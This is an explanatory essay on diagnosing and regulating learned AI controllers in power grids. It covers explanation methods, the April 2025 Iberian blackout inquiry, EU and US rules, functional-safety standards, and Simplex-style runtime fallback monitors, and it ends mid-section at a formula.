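Suppose a relay disconnects a solar plant during a brief rise in voltage that the plant should have tolerated. An engineer reads the relay's two settings, the voltage at which it acts and the time it waits, and compares them with the grid's connection rules. If the threshold is too low, the engineer raises it, injects a test voltage to confirm the repair, and checks other plants for the same setting. The Iberian inquiry found faults of this kind. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the limits in the rules, and some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a short spike pass.

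A neural policy has no explicit threshold that an engineer can read to explain a bad command. Even a small network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has 65,536 weights between those layers alone, and a bad command depends on thousands of them together. The same weights also produce the good commands, so an engineer can't simply pick out faulty weights and correct them. Retraining changes many weights at once and may alter the controller's behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, calls the difficulty of understanding such changes "update opacity".

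Some failures of learned controllers have causes that an engineer can understand. The inputs may arrive in the wrong units, the code around the network may contain a bug, or the reward function may give too little weight to something important, as Jiangsu's did to slight overloads. It makes sense to check for these first.

### A voltage controller with a drifting sensor

In an invented example, a neural network at a substation raises the voltage by connecting capacitor banks. Every five minutes it receives 20 measurements, including the local voltage and the output of nearby solar farms. The voltage should stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, with a target of 1.00. In spring the voltage sensor begins to read too low, and the error grows by 0.01 each month.

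For months nothing appears to be wrong. If $v$ is the true voltage and $b$ is the sensor's error, the reading is $v+b$. A controller that holds the reading at the target $r$ therefore produces a true voltage of

$$v=r-b$$

After three months $b$ is −0.03, so the log shows a steady 1.00 while the true voltage is 1.03. The more closely the controller tracks its target, the more normal the log looks. The same can happen with a PID loop, but a learned controller that keeps training, as Jiangsu's did twice a week, would also learn from the false readings.

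Other controllers can mask the problem for longer. The next substation connects reactors to lower the higher voltage, so its own voltage stays normal until it has no reactors left. The first alarm may then come from a substation where the sensor and the controller both work properly.

In the fourth month, on a sunny Sunday with little demand, the true voltage is 1.03 and the sensor reads 0.99. The controller connects two capacitor banks, the voltage rises to 1.06, and a solar farm disconnects. A conventional rule that connects a bank when the reading falls below 0.97 would have done nothing. In the network's training simulations, a slightly low reading in strong sunshine usually came just before a steep fall in voltage, so training rewarded early action. The controller issues this command only when the reading is slightly low and the sunshine is strong.

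Investigators might start by replaying the logged inputs through a stored copy of the network. If the copy produces the same command, the command came from the policy and not from a corrupted message or an altered program. Replaying the earlier months with slightly different inputs would show how close the controller had come to the same action before. But replay cannot expose the faulty sensor, because the log contains the false reading. Identifying the faulty sensor requires an independent measurement, such as one from a second voltage sensor at the same point.

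Investigators can narrow the search by changing one input at a time. Raising the voltage reading to 1.03 cancels the command, and so does lowering the solar reading, while changing any of the other 18 inputs makes no difference. They still can't tell which of the two readings is wrong, because the command depends on the accurate solar reading as much as on the false voltage.

This test can also miss a cause. If either of two conditions is enough to trigger a command and both are present, changing either one alone doesn't change the command, so both look irrelevant. Testing combinations solves this, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs changed together. With ten possible values for each of the 20 inputs, there are 200 single-input tests, 19,000 tests of two inputs and $10^{20}$ tests of all 20.

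A simulator can show what the grid would have done after a different command. Without the two capacitor banks, the voltage stays at 1.03 and the solar farm stays connected. Engineers can also simulate the drifting sensor in thousands of other conditions to find out whether the bad command was rare. But the results depend on how accurately the simulator models the grid. If the solar farm disconnected at 1.06 only because someone had entered the wrong setting, a simulator that assumes the correct setting would keep it connected, and the simulated event would end harmlessly.

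With these tests and a second sensor, investigators could explain the incident well enough to prevent a repeat. They would still not know why training produced this response, or which other combinations of inputs might trigger it.

Investigators also need the network and its log, and the vendor may hold both. The utility may have only the commands and readings that its own control centre stored. The vendor would then be best placed to explain the failure, but it could also be liable for it. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes a similar gap in automated decisions about loans and jobs in the EU, where the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence.

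### Explaining a policy by its inputs

Researchers have developed several ways to explain a learned policy. Input attribution divides the responsibility for an action among the inputs, and a common version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let $f(S)$ be the controller's output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all the others have typical values. With a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

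$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

This is the average difference that input $i$ makes when its actual value replaces its typical one, taken over every order in which the inputs' values could be replaced. Calculating it exactly is slow with many inputs, so engineers usually use a family of approximations called SHAP.

In the substation example, the controller's output is a command to connect two banks. The low reading and the strong sunshine are both necessary, so each is assigned a share of one bank. If either condition alone had been enough to connect both banks, the shares would be the same. Yet a new sensor would have prevented the command only in the first case, where both conditions were necessary.

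An attribution also depends on what it is meant to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions, and corrects conceptual problems in earlier explanations. For example, the time of day might determine which of two equivalent capacitor banks a controller connects. It would then have a large effect on the controller's behaviour but none on the voltage.

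Researchers commonly test an explanation by removing the inputs it marks as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs, as *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. A large drop suggests that the explanation identified inputs the policy depends on. But removing an input can also create a situation the policy never met in training, so some of the drop may come from this distribution shift.

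A more direct test changes something inside the model and compares the effect with the attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features had large effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in the two versions of the test. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. In one version, reading the weights of a linear model gave a correlation of 0.41 for direction.

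These figures may not apply to a voltage controller, which is a very different model, but the distinction between size and direction still applies. If an explanation correctly identified the voltage reading as important but got the direction wrong, engineers would look for a sensor that reads too high when it actually reads too low.

### Decision trees that imitate the network

Another approach is to train a simple model to copy the network and then read the copy. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tried this on a simulated 14-bus grid. They trained a neural network to relieve overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects inside substations, with 219 possible actions. They then trained a decision tree on the choices the network made when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no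 tests that lead to one of 100 leaves, each specifying an action.

The decision tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test cases, and one of its top three in 99.9%. But 89.6% of the samples fell into a single leaf, so the tree recommended the same reconfiguration for all of them. High overall agreement may therefore be poor evidence that the tree matches the network in the rare conditions where a failure is most likely. The action under investigation could also come from the 21.7% of cases where the two differ.

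The tree also seemed to rely mainly on how equipment was connected, whereas the network seemed to rely mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. An engineer who used the tree to find out why the network failed might therefore study the wrong measurements. The difference may be partly an artefact, because connections affect line loads and the method Dmitruka and Freivalds used to rank inputs is less reliable when inputs are related.

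The tree did better as a replacement for the network. In 100 test episodes, it kept the grid running for the full three weeks 59 times, compared with 37 for the network and 3 with no control. The network's training was incomplete, so a better-trained network might have beaten the tree. In one episode, the tree briefly let a line go above 120% of its limit. But when the tree runs the grid, its questions actually determine its actions, so an engineer can look up the branch that caused the overload.

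### Counterfactuals and the inside of the network

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have changed the action. For the substation, it might be that the controller would have connected no banks if the voltage reading had been 1.00 instead of 0.99. Engineers can confirm this by running the network, so unlike the tree, a counterfactual describes the controller's own model. It can still mislead them about the size of the fault, because a change of 0.01 would cancel the command but the sensor was wrong by 0.04. The smallest change may also be physically impossible, such as a rise in voltage at one point with no change at its neighbours.

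Researchers can also inspect the network's internal representations, for example by finding which conditions activate each neuron. They disagree about how much of a network can be understood this way. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who helped establish the view of networks as tangled black boxes, now considers most neurons readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. Their argument concerns language models. A small voltage network should be easier to understand, because it has far fewer neurons and engineers can test it on every kind of grid condition they can simulate. But a neuron that responds to a mixture of voltage, sunshine and line load may not correspond to anything engineers have a name for.

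Even a faithful explanation may not help an operator. People can find an explanation convincing when the recommendation is wrong, so their trust in it is a poor measure of whether it helps. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of AI that detects attacks on drones, also records what operators decide before and after they see the AI's advice and explanation. It measures how often they correct their own mistakes by following good advice, and how often they keep a correct judgement when the advice is bad. An explanation could improve the first and worsen the second. The same method would suit a grid control room if the test included some bad advice. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested their tree in simulation, which shows how well it controls a grid but not whether it helps an operator spot a mistake.

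Research on explainability in energy systems has also covered less urgent tasks than grid emergencies. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) demonstrates its methods on synthetic and real building data and leaves emergency control of transmission grids to future work.

### The inquiry into the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel that grew to 49 experts. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, all in conventional equipment, settings and procedures.

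The main problem was high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When they reduced output shortly after 12:32, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Generators then began to disconnect because the voltage was too high, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. Operators had reactors that could have helped but had to switch them by hand, and there was no time. The automatic defence plans worked as designed, but their designers had prepared mainly for low frequency, not high voltage.

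ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* gives the dates of the investigation. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) and El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) give the dates of the Spanish regulator's penalty cases.

| Date | Time since the blackout | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | 2 weeks | The panel starts work |
| 3 October 2025 | 5 months | Factual report on the sequence of events |
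| 20 March 2026 | Nearly 11 months | Final report, with causes and recommendations |
| 3 December 2026 | 19 months | The regulator has calculated its first fines but not yet sent them |
| March 2027 | 23 months | The regulator expects to close about fifty cases, leaving the one against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, until last |

The penalty cases have to settle legal responsibility, so their length is weak evidence of how hard the technical diagnosis was. The panel's difficulties are better evidence. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E asked the Spanish government for help in *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), because local network operators and generating companies were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. In August, ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reported that problems with Spanish data had put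 the panel behind its original schedule, while Portugal and France had supplied their data on time.

The panel investigating the Iberian blackout never obtained some records. At the time of the factual report, it did not know why two sets of solar plants near Badajoz, together producing about 725 megawatts, had disconnected, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The final report still could not identify the cause of some disconnections before the collapse. The plants' owners said that they had no fault recordings to provide, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). The panel also had no firm explanation for the loss of 208 megawatts from smaller wind and solar plants in the first minute.

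WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that it could not always determine the order of events because some data lacked accurate time stamps. The two Badajoz disconnections were 0.36 seconds apart, so a clock error of half a second at one site would have been enough to reverse their recorded order. Digital Substation adds that there were too few high-speed measuring devices to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout.

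The panel nevertheless worked out the main mechanism, partly by simulation, and its recommendations for voltage control don't depend on knowing why every plant disconnected. For several plants, investigators lacked a recording, which better interpretability would not have supplied. If learned controllers had been running those plants, investigators would have lacked the same recordings and would also have had to explain each controller's decisions. The panel recommended that companies be able to deliver standard forensic data within 24 hours of a major event, and that grid operators save a common model of the grid immediately after one. Both measures would also help investigators diagnose failures of learned controllers.

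### When a controller's decision can be replayed

Utilities may not be keeping the records needed to diagnose a failure of an AI system. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's decisions, but this was a professional judgement rather than a survey result, so the true share is uncertain. Much of the gap in records would be easy to close, because ordinary logging can capture what a system read and did. Only the reasons for its decisions require explanation methods.

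In one respect, a learned controller is easier to investigate than a person. Engineers can record every input to a neural network and rerun its decision as often as they like, including with one alarm removed. An operator can't face the same emergency again or remember every reading on the screen, and may honestly give the wrong reason for an action.

Storing a controller's inputs costs little. A controller that receives 20 numbers every five minutes produces about 17 megabytes of inputs a year, at eight bytes per number. Even if it received them 50 times a second, the total would be about 250 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap disk.

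To replay a decision exactly, engineers need the version of the network that was running at the time, the software that prepared its inputs, any stored memory of earlier readings, and any random numbers the controller used. Even then, small differences in how two computers round their arithmetic can occasionally change a close decision. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) points to the same problem in AI systems generally, whose behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on models that may not give the same answer twice.

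A fixed neural network in a local controller can meet these conditions fairly easily. A language-model agent on a vendor's cloud service is much harder to replay, because the vendor may update or withdraw the model, and the agent's tools may return different results the next day. The utility can keep a transcript of what the agent received and did, but may be unable to rerun the decision.

When AI only gives advice, the log also has to record how the operator used it. With GridOptions, the control-room tool that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, a record of the final switching wouldn't show whether the operator followed one of the suggested plans, combined two or ignored them all.

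Replay also reproduces only the controller's decision, not the grid's response. If investigators change an input or a command, they need a simulator to work out what would have happened next, including how every other controller would have reacted. If a hundred controllers acted within a few seconds, investigators can tell from the logs which one started the disturbance only if the controllers' clocks agree.

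## How interpretable must an AI controller be?

Most rules for AI in critical infrastructure require records, test results and human oversight, but few require an explanation of individual decisions. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand. Others think testing and hard limits give better assurance than explanations. Still others would base the degree of interpretability required on how much authority a controller has and how long a person has to intervene.

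### The case for readable models

Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* objects to the common practice of training an inscrutable model and then explaining it with a second, simpler one. An explanation that always matched the original model would make that model unnecessary, while one that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. By the same measure, the decision tree that agreed with its grid-control network in 78.3% of cases is wrong about more than one decision in five.

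Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, many models usually fit the data about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. In criminal justice, for example, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may use more than 130 factors.

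She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

Grid control seems to suit Rudin's argument, because voltages and line loads are structured, meaningful inputs. The decision tree that outlasted the neural network it was derived from in simulation supports it, although the network was not fully trained. PNNL's emergency-control tests don't settle the question, because they compared a learned policy with the existing rule, not with the best readable policy that could be trained on the same faults.

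A simple policy can also be easier to prove safe. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted decision trees from neural policies and verified them mathematically. They proved that one tree never lost a toy version of the video game Pong. A power grid has far more states than Pong, so this result doesn't show that the method would work at that scale.

Readable controls also make shared flaws easier to find, as with Germany's 50.2 hertz threshold, but people can still miss mistakes in them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better but were worse at spotting its large errors, possibly because they had too much information to take in. The participants weren't engineers with weeks to review a design, so the result is more relevant to live advice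 in a control room than to inspection before installation.

### The case for tests and limits

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Their justification was evidence that it helped, and London thinks the same standard should apply to medical AI. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly consider current explanation methods unreliable for individual medical decisions and recommend thorough validation instead.

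For a controller, this means measuring how often it fails and enclosing it in limits that it cannot override. The measurement can be precise. If a controller fails on a fraction $p$ of emergencies, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, engineers therefore need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

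tests without a failure. About 3,000 clean tests would support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand emergencies. PNNL's 56,000 scenarios would be ample by this measure if the controller had failed in none of them.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the emergencies the controller will face, so a flaw in the simulator undermines it no matter how many tests engineers run. An update also weakens the claim, because the old tests were run on a different network. Engineers could repeat thousands of simulations after each of the Jiangsu controller's twice-weekly updates, but they wouldn't see thousands of real faults before the next update.

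The analogy with medicine is also weaker for a fleet of controllers. A drug's rare side effect usually harms patients at different times, so an average rate describes the danger fairly well. But if the controllers' rare failures all happen in the same heatwave, the average rate does not reflect the danger. Testing can address this only if engineers run many controllers together in one simulated grid.

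Hard limits work even when nobody knows why a controller chose an action. A limit on voltage set points, for example, blocks an extreme command whatever its cause. But someone must know which limits matter, and a sequence of permitted actions can still be harmful. In the example of the drifting sensor, every command would have passed a check that used the same false reading.

### Authority and time

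Several regulators and agencies would demand more from controllers with more power to act. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a scale of AI autonomy that runs from insight, where AI helps a person decide, through collaboration and supervised operation to full autonomy. It noted that higher levels may need closer scrutiny. CISA and its partners draw a similar distinction between passive and active AI. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes, but the agencies warn that a problem with an active system can escalate before anyone notices.

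This approach is practical because a maintenance forecast and a circuit-breaker command don't need the same evidence. But a controller's authority and the time available to review its actions can create conflicting requirements. A controller that acts in milliseconds needs strong justification because nobody can stop it in time, but an explanation that arrives with its command is useless because nobody can act on it in time either.

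Authority is also hard to judge one controller at a time. A controller that charges a single car has almost no authority, but a large fleet of identical controllers could disturb a grid. A rule based on authority would therefore need to consider how many copies of a controller are in use as well as what each can do.

### Load shedding and dispatch

A controller that disconnects customers after a short circuit may have to act while motors are stalled and the voltage is collapsing, when nobody has time to read an explanation. A readable policy helps before installation, when an engineer can look for a branch that would disconnect a hospital, and again after a failure. Testing would show how often the controller does worse than the relays it would replace, which is probably more urgent to know. Engineers could study each scenario in which PNNL's learned method failed to beat the existing rule,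 and a readable policy would make that work much easier.

Rudin's standard would allow a black box here only if it outperformed every readable alternative. Supporters of testing would allow it if the measured failure rate and the limits were good enough. Under the approach based on authority, the controller would need the strictest evidence in advance and complete records afterwards, but no live explanation. A cautious utility could adopt all of these requirements. The disagreement is over a controller that sheds less load than the current rule, as PNNL's did, but that nobody can read. Rejecting it would mean disconnecting more customers in most emergencies to avoid a failure of unknown size.

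Dispatch is slower. A schedule that sets each power station's output for the next day leaves hours for review, and an operator can check it without knowing how the AI produced it. Ordinary power-flow software can confirm that the schedule meets demand, respects line limits and satisfies the N-1 rule. This check would catch an unsafe schedule equally well whether a neural network or a person produced it.

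A check that a schedule is permissible would not catch one that is permissible but poor. Suppose a model keeps too little reserve near a city because its training data included no major football final on a hot evening. An operator who can see that the model treated the day as an ordinary Sunday can correct the mistake. Rudin argues that it is hard to combine a black box's output with outside information in this way. Dispatchers also have a readable alternative, a conventional optimiser whose costs and constraints an engineer wrote down. An opaque dispatch model therefore needs stronger justification than an opaque load-shedding policy, whose main alternative is a crude threshold.

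### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements for infrastructure do not apply yet. Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most duties fall on the provider (usually the vendor) rather than the deployer (usually the infrastructure operator).

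Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee, override and stop the system, with measures that suit its risk and autonomy. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must also log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months.

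None of this forbids a neural network or prescribes an explanation method. Even the duty to make output interpretable can be read in more than one way. The command "Disconnect 40 megawatts at this substation" is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show why the controller chose it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but it excludes the infrastructure category, so a household that lost power because of a learned load-shedding policy could not use it to find out why.

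The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and left Articles 12 to 15 unchanged.

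Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years without meeting these requirements. The amendments don't specify whether retraining a network counts as a significant change in design, so it may be unclear whether a controller that keeps learning remains exempt.

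It is also unclear which controllers count as safety components. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, describes a narrow test. The system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and a government must have designated its operator as a critical entity. The same system is outside the infrastructure category if an undesignated company runs it.

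| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to monitored traffic, to protect physical safety | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures | Yes |
| Measuring pressure in a water-pressure monitoring system | Yes |
| Forecasting demand to optimise a grid, with separate safety functions | No |
| Predicting pipeline maintenance, with independent safety systems | No |
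| Advising on traffic flow without directly changing it | No |

A learned load-shedding policy would probably qualify, because its purpose is to limit harm. The Jiangsu voltage controller would be a harder case if it operated in Europe, since it corrects unsafe voltages and also reduces transmission losses. The *Digital Omnibus* excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as optimisation and automation, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The second provision could cover controllers that vendors market as efficiency tools. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predate the final wording, and they state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

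Recital 55 of the original act describes infrastructure safety components as protective systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function". On a strict reading, an AI that shuts down an overheating pump would qualify as a safety component, but the AI that runs the pump might not. The provision on dangerous failures suggests that it would, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

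### State and grid rules in the United States

New York has chosen to find out what AI its utilities use before setting technical requirements. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities must describe how they use AI and what kind of model is involved, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days. The review covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

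A utility can satisfy this order with an inventory, without explaining a decision, proving a failure rate or showing that a person can intervene. The inventory is still useful because a regulator needs to know which utilities have advisory or closed-loop systems before it can set different requirements for each type. Arizona is at an earlier stage. In March, the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announced an inquiry into AI in the daily operation of energy and water systems.

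An older American rule comes closer to requiring an explanation, although it was not written for AI. NERC's reliability standard PRC-004 requires the owners of protection systems on the high-voltage grid to investigate when one operates wrongly. They must find the cause and plan a correction, or declare that they could not find the cause. The standard would probably cover a learned relay, but it would not cover a learned dispatch tool. For a neural network, it would be difficult to decide what counts as a cause. An auditor might accept "The network had not seen this kind of fault in training", but that finding would give an engineer little to repair.

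### Functional safety and nuclear power

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing the right thing, such as a valve closing when pressure rises. Its general standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that acts only occasionally, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of failure when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean tests needed to show the upper limit |
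|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

The last column applies the earlier formula. Meeting that figure would not be enough for certification, because IEC 61508 also requires a disciplined process for specifying, designing and checking software. A neural network fits that process badly, since no engineer wrote a specification for each weight. For every level except the lowest, the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults. The standard is voluntary, but laws, regulators or contracts can require compliance.

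ISO and IEC addressed AI more directly in their 2024 technical report TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the simplest class. They don't fully cover the middle class, but additional evidence can fill the gaps. No known combination of methods is sufficient for the remaining class. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that cannot affect them. It is informative and sets no requirements, and the two organisations began work on a technical specification to follow it.

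A vendor can therefore simplify its task by keeping a learned controller out of the safety function. A neural network might optimise a boiler's fuel use while a conventional device shuts the boiler down if the pressure gets too high. The safety case then depends on the conventional device, and the network can stay opaque as long as it can't interfere with it.

Nuclear regulators go further on shared failures. Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required applicants for new digital protection systems to analyse what would happen if a shared software fault disabled them. If such a fault could defeat the protection, the plant needs another way to perform the same function, one that the fault is unlikely to affect. Operators also need independent manual controls for the most critical safety functions. In 2023 the commission gave applicants more freedom to justify their designs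 with risk calculations. The policy applies to conventional software and would also apply to a neural network.

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published non-binding joint principles for AI, which build on established safety engineering. Under these principles, how much care an AI needs depends mainly on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A plant operator will probably find it easier to show that the reactor remains safe when the AI is wrong than to show that the AI will always be right.

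### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most specific advice on AI in operational technology is the voluntary guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and their partners. They encourage operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible. But they say it is an open question whether these tools would be adequate for operational technology, so they do not rely on explanations alone.

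Much of their advice could come from supporters of testing. Operators should try an AI system first on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. They should know when it becomes unreliable and compare its false alarms with the number of faults. This comparison matters because faults are rare. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and a detector catches every fault but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

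The agencies also want logs of inputs, outputs and times, and a separate identity for the AI, so that its actions can be distinguished from those of people and other machines. They recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, and advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They note that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, so operators have to adapt them.

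NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which the agencies recommend, is voluntary too. It lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety and reliability. Under the framework, organisations should balance these characteristics for each use, but it sets no minimum for the interpretability of a voltage controller.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Explanation of one decision | Record | Tested performance | Human oversight |
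|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure systems | Binding from December 2027 | Output must be interpretable; no public right to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York's reports | Binding | No | Inventory only | No | No |
| NERC's PRC-004 | Binding | Cause of a wrong operation, if found | Yes | No | No |
| NRC policy on digital protection | Applied through licensing | No | Yes | Yes, with analysis of shared faults | Independent manual controls |
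| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless law or contract requires it | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
| CISA's joint guidance | Voluntary | Encouraged | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Models that operators share

None of the rules in the table requires utilities to tell one another, or a common regulator, that their controllers contain the same model. The NRC's analysis of shared faults covers one plant at a time. CISA and its partners advise operators to make vendors disclose where a product's AI comes from, but that information would go only to the customer who asked. The EU AI Act requires a vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information the vendor needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking that duty, but it also applies only within a single supply chain. Two water companies could each hold a complete file on their pump controllers without knowing that they use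 the same neural network.

New York's inventories could help if the commission asked for each model's vendor, name and version, not just a category such as "classical machine learning". The commission could then count how many utilities depend on each model. If one model ran half the state's substations, it could ask for a joint test, even if each utility's own use looked minor.

EU financial regulation already does something similar. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep registers of their technology suppliers and give them to supervisors. European authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on, and designated 19 as critical in November 2025. The registers record contracts for technology services, so they may not show when different vendors have built their products on the same AI model.

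A similar register for power and water would create a security risk, because a list of which model runs which substation would be useful to an attacker. Governments already treat some of this information as sensitive. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft EU guidelines would let operators ask AI vendors for a compliant product without disclosing that they are designated as critical entities. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping the register confidential and publishing only how concentrated the market is.

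## What takes over automatically when the AI controller fails?

An opaque AI controller can run a plant safely if a simpler system can take over in time. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the controller's actions during operation and switches to a trusted fallback when the plant might breach a safety limit. This works well for a single site with good measurements and a fallback that still suits the plant, but it can cause new problems if hundreds of sites switch in the same minute.

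### The Simplex design

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A high-performance controller runs the plant most of the time. It can be a neural network and needs no proof of safety. A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor switches control to the fallback if the plant is heading for an unsafe state. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

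The fallback can perform much worse than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the AI, only keep the plant safe. For the simulated sewer agent, the network's old start-stop rule could serve as the fallback. The old rule would let more water overflow, but the pumps would keep running.

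In a well-known example from May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A conventional program, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce the field. The high-performance controller in this case was a human pilot, but the program would have worked the same way with a neural network flying the aircraft.

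The safety argument doesn't depend on the high-performance controller, so engineers don't have to repeat the argument when that controller changes. This is a large advantage for a network that changes often, like Jiangsu's. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the high-performance controller, because runtime assurance supplements that confidence but doesn't replace it.

### The last safe moment to switch

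The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a storm-water tank overflows at 10 metres, the water can rise by 0.5 metres a minute, and the backup pump needs two minutes to take effect. The water could rise by a metre in that time, so the monitor must switch by the time the level reaches 9 metres. If the level sensor can read 0.2 metres too low, the monitor must switch at a reading of 8.8 metres.

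If the monitor checks the level only once a minute, the water could rise another 0.5 metres between checks, which lowers the switching level to 8.3 metres. In general,

$$L_{\text{switch}}=L_{\max}-r\,(t_b+\Delta)-e$$

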